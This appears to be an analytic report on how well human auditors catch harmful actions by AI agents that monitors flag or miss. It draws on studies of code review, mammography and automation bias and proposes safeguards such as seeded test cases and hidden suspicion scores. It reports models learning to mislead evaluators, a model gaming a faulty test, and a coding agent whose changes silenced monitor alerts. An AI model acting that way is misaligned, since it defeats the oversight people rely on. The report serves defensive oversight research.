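Some reviewers stopped looking after finding the wrong problem. Eight of the explanations for missing the less familiar flaw were that the reviewer had mistaken an ordinary bug in the code for the vulnerability. Auditors of one of the sabotaged research records may also have stopped after finding one problem. Four of the five fully identified one major flaw, but none found the other two.

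Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of instructions more directly in *Less is More*. They planted two flaws in 160 lines of code: an error message that could write private data to a log, and an outdated method of protecting passwords. They randomly assigned 150 participants to four groups.

| What reviewers received | Number of reviewers | Found the private data in the log | Found the outdated password method |
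|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Instructions to focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Those instructions and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Those instructions and a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Telling reviewers to focus on security roughly tripled the share who found the password flaw. The paper's headline result, an eightfold increase, is a ratio of odds. Adding a checklist made no significant further difference, although both checklists included items that pointed to the planted flaws. Even with the tailored checklist, more than half of the reviewers missed the private data.

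A developer's auditors know they are looking for harm, so the reviewers with security instructions are the better comparison. Their detection rates, between 46% and 68%, are in line with the 50% in the running example. But "look for harm" is a much vaguer instruction than "look for security flaws", and an auditor who is thinking about stolen data might not notice a badly designed safety test. Giving each auditor a specific kind of harm to look for may help. The planted flaws were also well-known mistakes that nobody had tried to disguise, so 50% is probably too high for harm that an agent deliberately hides.

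### When harm is rare

In all of these experiments, participants saw harmful material far more often than a developer's auditors would. People miss a larger share of targets when the base rate is low, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. The effect occurs in laboratory searches even when people can look at each picture for as long as they like.

Airport screeners and radiologists both search for rare targets. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, breast screening in North America involves three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, whereas in standard laboratory searches half the pictures contain a target. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested how much this difference matters in a working hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*.

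Over nine months, researchers secretly added 100 mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to the workload of 14 specialist radiologists. They added the cases slowly enough that the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. A single radiologist read each added case, and together the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. This time they knew they were in a study, and half of the cases they read showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed earlier, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

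Evans and colleagues think this happens mainly because radiologists demand more evidence when cancer is rare. On this view, they become less willing to report an unclear case and stop searching sooner. That would also lead to fewer false alarms, and the false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), although the difference could be due to chance. An earlier laboratory study of radiologists found that prevalence did not affect AUC. A developer that tests its auditors on a set with many harmful cases may therefore estimate their AUC fairly but overestimate their sensitivity.

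The two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain it, because radiologists should be more careful with what seem to be real patients than with a laboratory exercise.

Auditors in the running example see what they are looking for about as rarely as radiologists do. When the monitor works, the 200 highest-scoring actions include the week's one harmful action 70% of the time, so about 0.35% of the audited actions are harmful. Harmful actions are much rarer in random audits. At 40 audits a week, a team would expect to review one harmful action about every 48 years, and anyone would find it hard to stay alert for something so rare.

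In the hospital results, rarity roughly tripled the odds that radiologists would miss a cancer. If it did the same for the auditors of the research records, their sensitivity would fall from 55% to about 28%. This is only an illustration, because mammograms and agent logs are very different, but it suggests that tests with many harmful cases substantially overstate how often auditors would catch harm when it is rare.

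### Agents that learn to persuade

An auditor often reads the agent's own account of what it did, and training may make that account more convincing. Developers commonly train models on human approval, by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that software predicts they would. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to recognise. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

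In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each one. They accepted 41% of the wrong answers before the model was trained on approval and 65% afterwards. With a more general reward, based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70%. In a programming task with a ten-minute limit, acceptance of wrong solutions rose from 30% to 48%. The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases.

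The evaluators were trying at least as hard as before. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. But its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' tests. Without being told to mislead people, the model had learned to produce work that looked right under the simple checks evaluators tend to use.

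Wen and colleagues used small models that are now old, and their evaluators had minutes rather than an hour, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current agent would mislead an expert. There is more recent evidence that models sometimes put passing a check before doing the job. In Ozer and Nti's coding experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol usually satisfied a faulty test and seldom explained the conflict clearly. However, the experiment measured the model's conduct, not whether a person reading its work would be fooled. The research records don't settle the question either, because a person wrote them.

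Developers should be careful about training agents on auditors' verdicts, because doing so would carry the same risk that led OpenAI to keep its monitors' flags out of the reward.

### What different detection rates would mean

In the running example, targeted audits catch a harmful action 35% of the time, which is 70% multiplied by an auditor sensitivity of 50%. The table shows the results at other sensitivities, and its last column applies the rule of three.

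| Auditor sensitivity | Chance of catching one harmful action | Average wait if an agent takes one a week | Most harmful actions a week consistent with 2,000 clean random audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 7.1 weeks | 750 |
| 50% | 35% | 2.9 weeks | 300 |
| 80% | 56% | 1.8 weeks | about 190 |

If auditors recognised 20% of the harmful actions they reviewed, even a monitor that always ranked the harmful action in the top 200 would give only a 20% chance of catching it. That is lower than the 35% chance with the current monitor and auditors who recognise half of the harmful actions they review.

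The evidence supports estimating auditors' success rates separately for different kinds of harm. A rate of 80% is realistic when people know that something is wrong and are looking for a well-known flaw in a short piece of code, but 20% is closer when they have to explain exactly how someone sabotaged a long project. A developer that used one average for both would be too confident about the subtle cases, which are also the ones a monitor is most likely to pass on without a clear explanation.

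### More time, specialists and second opinions

Extending an audit from 30 to 90 minutes seems to improve detection too little to justify the extra hour for this kind of work. Shenoy and colleagues recorded their auditors' views every 30 minutes. The AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.56 and then to 0.59, but even the full rise could be due to chance. The number of fully identified flaws rose from 22 to 27 in the second half-hour and stayed there in the third. Between the first report and the last, auditors identified 19 flaws they had previously missed, but dropped 11 they had previously identified.

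Specialists might do better, though general experience does not reliably predict performance. Among the 15 auditors of research records who described their backgrounds and had audited sabotaged work, experience in machine learning or AI safety was not clearly related to performance. Shenoy and colleagues still think that people with more experience in AI safety research might do significantly better. In an earlier code-review experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, none of the 30 developers found all seven known flaws in a small web application, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate.

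Specific knowledge seems more useful. In the 2021 experiment, people who often reviewed code, or who actively considered security when they wrote it, were more likely to find the flaw. Two security engineers who tried out the material for the 2022 experiment each found both planted flaws. Two people are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the developer in the example needs only five auditors, so it can be selective. But the radiologists who missed 30% of cancers had between five and 30 years of experience, so even excellent specialists will miss a lot when targets are rare.

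A second auditor looks more promising. Shenoy and colleagues gave each audit full credit for a complete diagnosis and half credit for a partial one. Single audits scored 21.9% on average, and taking the better answer from two audits raised the average to 33.9%. If the two auditors' misses had been independent, the pair would have scored about 39%, so the second auditor added roughly 70% as much as an independent one would have. But this assumes someone can tell which of the two diagnoses is right.

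With 200 audits a week, the developer could have two people review each of the top 100 actions instead of one person reviewing each of the top 200. The top 100 contain the harmful action 65% of the time. If two auditors together recognised 75% of harmful actions, as they would if their misses were independent, they would catch it 0.65 × 0.75 = 49% of the time, compared with 35% for single audits. If the second auditor added only 70% as much as in the independent case, the pair would still catch it 44% of the time. Double audits catch the harmful action more often than single audits as long as the pair recognises more than 54% of harmful actions.

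Double audits work here because the actions with the second hundred scores are rarely harmful. In a random sample, every action is equally likely to be harmful, so double audits would find about a quarter fewer harmful actions than single ones. They could also make false accusations more common. If each auditor wrongly suspects a third of harmless actions and the developer acts whenever either one is suspicious, the pair could wrongly suspect more than half of the harmless actions.

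Breast screening shows another limit on second opinions, which can't catch a cancer that isn't visible on the image. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and Zappa (1995), in *The detectability of breast cancer by screening mammography*, re-examined the earlier mammograms of 134 women in Florence whose cancers had not been reported at that screening. They classified 12% of the cases as screening errors and found minimal signs of cancer in another 26%. The earlier images in the remaining cases showed no sign of cancer. They concluded that a second reader could reduce errors but would lead to earlier detection in only a minority of cases. *ESR Essentials*, a more recent European screening guide, similarly reports that 30% to 50% of cancers were already visible on the previous mammogram.

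A second auditor who reads the same log can't find harm that left no trace in it. If auditors miss many harmful actions for this reason, a developer would gain more from better logs than from more auditors.

### Seeded test cases

None of the figures so far come from a developer's own auditors doing their usual work. To find out how good those auditors are, the developer has to mix test cases into the real cases they review. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

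Evans and colleagues suggest using their method as a routine quality check. They gave each added mammogram an invented name, identification number and medical record, and no radiologist reported noticing a case that seemed out of place. The radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report. An AI developer could likewise give each seeded action a realistic history, then intercept the auditor's report before anyone stopped a real agent.

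The developer would need many of these cases. If auditors caught 10 of 20, their true sensitivity could be from 27% to 73%. If they caught 50 of 100, the range would narrow to between 40% and 60%. At five seeded cases a week, or 2.5% of the audit budget, 20 cases would take four weeks and 100 would take about five months. The developer would also need separate results for obvious and subtle harm, which would take longer. GovAI has proposed that companies report how many synthetic attacks their reviewers escalate, which would make such results public.

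Seeded cases might also counteract the low-prevalence effect, but the developer would need more of them. Evans and colleagues thought that raising the share of cancers from 0.3% to 1% was too small a change to affect the radiologists' behaviour. To make harmful actions 10% of what auditors see, the developer would have to use 20 of its 200 weekly audits on seeded cases. That could be worthwhile, since the 20 real actions left unaudited would be the lowest-ranked ones and would rarely be harmful.

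Another option, which takes fewer resources, is a short practice session before each shift. Evans and colleagues note that, in the laboratory, a burst of images with many targets can influence how people search when targets become rare again. Nobody has shown that this works for agent logs. The auditors of research records learned the right answer after every audit, and this did not clearly help them, but most of them did only a few audits.

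The hardest part is making the test cases realistic. If they are cruder than the harm a real agent would cause, the measured sensitivity will be too high. If they share some irrelevant feature, such as an unusual file name, auditors may learn to recognise the tests rather than the harm. Good examples are also expensive to make, at least for long projects. A developer could keep costs down by adapting the synthetic attacks it already uses to test its monitors, though it would have to retire each attack once auditors had seen it.

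Evans and colleagues also added 50 mammograms from women without cancer. A developer should likewise include actions it knows to be harmless, so it can measure specificity too.

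## Do auditors share the monitors' mistakes?

If auditors catch 50 of 100 seeded cases, the developer knows how often they miss harm, but not whether they miss the same harm as the monitor. Their misses can overlap because the monitor usually selects which actions people audit, its rating can sway their judgement, and a harmful action that it rates as innocent may also look innocent to a person.

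### When the monitor chooses the cases

In the running example, auditors review only the week's 200 highest-scoring actions. Even if they never see the suspicion scores and their judgement has nothing in common with the monitor's, they don't review the 30% of harmful actions that the monitor ranks lower, and they miss half of the rest.

The correlation between the monitor's misses and the auditors' is therefore 0.48. It arises entirely because the monitor's ranking determines which actions the auditors see, and better auditors would make it higher. If the auditors recognised every harmful action they saw, they would catch 70% of harmful actions instead of 35%, but they would miss exactly the ones that the monitor had ranked too low, and the correlation would be 1.

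People's independent judgement can catch what the monitor misses only if they also see actions it scored low, for example through random audits. They may not see even the flagged actions. In the Slack case, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, the agent's changes stopped the monitor's alerts, though the monitor kept recording its findings, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

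### How a machine's rating sways people

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Much of the best data comes from breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and a trained reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, along with a CAD program's output. They had deliberately included many cancers that the program missed. The readers recalled so few of these patients for further tests that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the program's output.

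| What the program did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with its output | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

Readers who saw no marks may have searched less carefully. They may also have noticed something odd and taken the missing mark as reassurance. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study in response to the first. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms, but even excluding those six, readers with the program's output recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

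The readers did not seem to notice how badly the program was doing. It missed two-thirds of the cancers, about twice its usual share, yet five of the ten readers who filled in a questionnaire afterwards said its marks were more useful than in an earlier trial. A developer shouldn't rely on its auditors to notice that a monitor has got worse.

A newer experiment compares the same people with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less, with 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. This drop was much smaller than the fall in sensitivity, so readers may have looked at many of the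 cancers and dismissed them. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to an abstract of the eye-tracking work by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of experience directly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

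| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists always had a suggestion, so these gaps reflect both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions that the figures cannot be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

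*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that when the AI reported aneurysms that were not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers' ratings didn't change. But each group gave only 30 ratings in each condition. The eye-tracking study even found that readers cleared more healthy cases when the AI had wrongly marked them than when they read alone. Experts may be fairly good at rejecting false alarms, but a misleadingly low score seems harder to resist and is the more dangerous mistake for a developer.

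Skill may not protect people in the same way as experience. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a trial in which 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without a computer aid. The original analysis had found no average effect. But the six readers who were best at telling cancers from normal cases recognised 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 hardest cancers when they used the aid. The other 44 readers recognised 1.6 points more of the 45 easier cancers with it. The analysis was exploratory and six readers are very few, but the pattern makes sense, because the best readers judge more of the hard cases correctly on their own and so have more correct judgements to lose. A developer would want to hire similarly skilled people as auditors to look for subtle harm.

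There is less evidence about people who review text from language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. In the trial of secretly biased AI agents that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people made decisions with the agents' help rather than auditing them, so it is not a direct test either.

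Automation bias is also hard to measure. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors received a language model's risk estimate and a written interpretation. The study classified an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. By itself, that rule also counts mistakes the trainees would have made without any AI.

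### Cases that are hard for both

The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' second group never saw the program's output, so it could not have swayed them. They still recalled 90% of the cancers that the program had marked correctly and only 46% of those it had left unmarked. This 44-point gap is almost three-quarters of the 60-point gap among readers who saw the output. In this test, people and software missed the same cancers mostly because those cancers were hard for both.

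Patient Care reports a similar pattern for visible masses in another study. Without the computer's help, doctors recognised 82.7% of the cancers it would have marked and 37.4% of those it would have missed. With its help, they recognised 83.1% and 30.1%. The absence of a mark lowered doctors' recognition of the missed cancers by about seven percentage points, while shared difficulty accounted for the 45-point gap between the two groups when doctors worked without the computer.

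In that study, the odds that an unaided doctor would miss a cancer were about eight times as high if the computer had missed it too. The odds ratio is also about eight for Alberdi and colleagues' unaided readers, if we compare unmarked cancers with correctly marked ones and leave out the probably invisible cases. Suppose the same ratio applied to auditors in the running example, who recognise half of all harmful actions.

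| | If misses are independent | If the odds of a miss are eight times as high for low-scoring actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions recognised among the top 200 | 50% | 64% |
| Harmful actions recognised among lower scores | 50% | 18% |
| Chance that targeted audits catch the harmful action | 35% | 45% |
| Most low-scoring harmful actions a week consistent with 2,000 clean random audits | 300 | about 830 |

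When the same harmful actions are hard for both monitors and auditors to recognize, targeted audits look better, because the harmful actions that reach the auditors are mostly the obvious ones. Random audits also become worse at catching the harmful actions that monitors miss, which is their purpose.

The ratio from mammography also weakens the argument for choosing a person over a third monitor. A person who read every action would need to recognise only 23% of the harmful actions that the first two monitors missed to be the better choice. But with that ratio, a person who recognised half of all harmful actions would recognise only about 12% of the ones that both monitors missed. Then 2.3% of harmful actions would escape, compared with 2.05% with the third monitor.

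Mammograms may be a poor guide here, because readers and software look at the same picture, whereas an auditor can examine evidence outside the log. Readers and software also make some different mistakes. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the computer marked ten of 11 cancers that reviewers classified as errors by the original readers, but only five of 20 that had shown minimal signs on the earlier mammogram. Software seems much better at correcting human oversights than at finding barely visible cancers. Nobody has yet shown how often auditors catch what a monitor overlooks.

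Software and a human reader may miss the same cases because those cases are hard, and researchers can easily mistake this for the software influencing the reader. Suppose that half of the cases are easy and half are hard. The software and the reader each miss 10% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones, and neither affects the other. The reader will miss 43% of the cases that the software misses but only 24% of the others, so the software may appear to have misled the reader. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) warn about this mistake in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* and suggest calling such a gap a "coherence index", a term that doesn't imply a cause.

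They also show why a developer should know on which cases its auditors rely on the monitor. In their invented example, readers with a computer aid miss 18.9% of cancers. Making the aid ten times less likely to fail on easy cases lowers the miss rate only to 18.7%, since readers do almost as well on those cases when the aid fails. The same improvement on difficult cases, which are a tenth of the total, lowers it to 17.1%.

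Shared mistakes also limit what a developer can gain by combining people's judgements with a monitor's scores. Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied this in 2022 by having people and algorithms separately classify distorted pictures of animals and everyday objects. OpenGov Asia reports that combining a person's and an algorithm's answers and confidence ratings worked better than using either alone or combining two people or two algorithms. But a less accurate partner helps only if the difference in accuracy is small enough, and how small depends on how correlated their errors are.

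A simpler case shows why. Suppose that a monitor and a person each estimate how harmful an action is, neither is biased, and the person's errors are typically larger. Giving the person's estimate some weight in an average reduces the error only if

correlation between their errors < (typical size of monitor's errors) / (typical size of person's errors).

If the person's errors are twice as large, the correlation has to be below 0.5. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) adds that both sides have to be calibrated, meaning that they are right more often when they are more confident. The auditors of sabotaged research records might not meet this condition, since their suspicion ratings may have been no better than guesses.

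Influence and shared difficulty can also reinforce each other. Suppose an auditor thinks an action is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, then reads an explanation from the agent that is four times as likely if the action is harmless. The auditor should now put the chance of harm at 20%. If the monitor gave the action a low score because of the same explanation, the score adds no information. An auditor who treats the score as independent evidence of equal strength would put the chance at about 6%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls this kind of mistake "correlation neglect".

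### Safeguards and their price

The simplest protection is to hide the suspicion score until the auditor has recorded a judgement. This has almost no drawback in random audits. If a visible low score reduced sensitivity by the same proportion as in the eye-tracking study, auditors who normally recognise 50% of harmful actions would recognise about 27%. In targeted audits, auditors can guess that the score was high, so the developer should mix targeted and random cases in one unlabelled queue.

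Hiding the score permanently would waste information. In the comparison of standard and computer-aided reading, computer assistance raised the share of cancers that 19 radiologists recognised from 32% to 42%, though false alarms rose too. A developer could let auditors see the score after they record a judgement. If the second look took ten minutes, the same 200 hours would cover 171 audits instead of 200, which would lower the chance of catching the harmful action by only about half a percentage point.

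However, an auditor's first judgement has to count even after they see the monitor's score. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six radiologists rated 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they gave their own rating first, they still revised it towards the AI's in 33.9% of cases. A developer could let auditors add a concern after seeing the score but require a second auditor to review the action before a concern is withdrawn. If auditors wrongly suspected a third of harmless actions, this rule would require about 70 second audits a week for the whole queue, but only about 14 if it applied to 40 random audits.

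Showing heatmaps of the areas behind the AI's rating cut both rates by about half in that experiment. A monitor could similarly highlight the log entries behind its score. But the researchers had altered the ratings by hand, so the heatmaps may have contradicted them. A monitor with a real blind spot would probably highlight evidence that supported its mistake. Warnings are even easier to add. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that a strong warning about the computer's failures reduced over-reliance, while a milder one had no effect.

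An AI summary might reduce an hour's audit to 15 minutes, which would turn 40 random audits a week into 160. If auditors could recognise harm mentioned in a summary as reliably as harm in the raw record, they would find more harm using summaries as long as the summaries mentioned it more than a quarter of the time. But a summariser that misses the same kinds of harm as the monitor might never mention the harm that random audits are meant to find. Summaries are easier to defend for targeted audits, where the monitor has already detected something. For random audits, the auditor should at least read the raw record before the summary.

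Auditors also need a record that agents can't change and an alert path that doesn't depend on the system it reports on. Even without tampering, ordinary faults can erase logs and disrupt monitoring at the same time. OpenAI says a migration in November 2025 caused some audit logs for its API platform to go missing, while an unrelated fault disrupted the monitoring that might have revealed the problem. The company had no alert for a fall in log volume and learned of the gap from a customer. It opened an incident in February 2026.

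A developer can send a harmless test alert every day and have software compare the number of findings in the monitor's record with the number of alerts people received. This comparison should have revealed the problem in the Slack case. According to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, monitoring for Codex already runs in the service that handles model requests, out of the agent's reach. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of workload and to terminate any workload that falls short. With these measures, the developer has to maintain and secure a second system, and some harmless work stops when that system fails.

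Auditors from the product team have a reason to accept innocent explanations, because their launch depends on a clean result. Outsiders have less reason to, but they also know less about what the agents were supposed to do. If this made each audit take 80 minutes instead of 60, the developer could do 150 a week. Using the earlier figure of 68% for the top 150 scores, outsiders would catch the harmful action 34% of the time instead of 35%, a small loss in return for their independence. They might make more false accusations, though, and product staff would have to spend time answering their questions.

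Such a team also needs some protection from reorganisation. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. That entry, which an AI system wrote, gives no evidence that the new groups are less independent.

### How to measure the remaining overlap

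A developer could measure how much auditors' mistakes overlap with its monitors' by using the synthetic attacks it already tests the monitors with. Suppose it runs 1,000 attacks through a monitor, which misses 100. It then gives auditors those 100, another 100 that the monitor caught, and some harmless cases. Because the monitor's verdict no longer decides what auditors see, selection can't affect the result.

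For each attack, software would decide at random whether the auditor sees the monitor's score. Among auditors who don't see it, the difference in detection rate between attacks the monitor caught and attacks it missed measures shared difficulty. Among attacks the monitor missed, the difference in detection rate between auditors who see the score and those who don't measures how much the score influences them. Each auditor should see each attack only once, mixed into ordinary work like any other seeded case. At 20 attacks a week, or a tenth of the audit budget, this would take ten weeks.

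With 50 attacks in each group, a difference in detection of less than about 20 percentage points could be due to chance. This sample is large enough to detect an influence as large as the one in the eye-tracking study, but not the seven-point effect that Patient Care reported. To detect an effect that small, the developer would need many more attacks or several auditors for each attack.

The developer should report how many of the monitor's misses its auditors catch, as well as the correlation between their misses. Suppose the auditors recognise 50% of the attacks that the monitor catches and 12% of those it misses. The correlation would be only 0.23, which sounds low, but the highest possible value with these miss rates is 0.31. The auditors would still miss 88% of the attacks that the monitor misses, which are the ones the developer most needs them to find.

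The choice of attacks can also make auditors look more independent of the monitors than they are, because an auditor is more likely to recognise harm that another person thought of. The developer could include AI-written attacks, but a person would still have to confirm that each one was harmful, and might reject the examples that auditors would miss.
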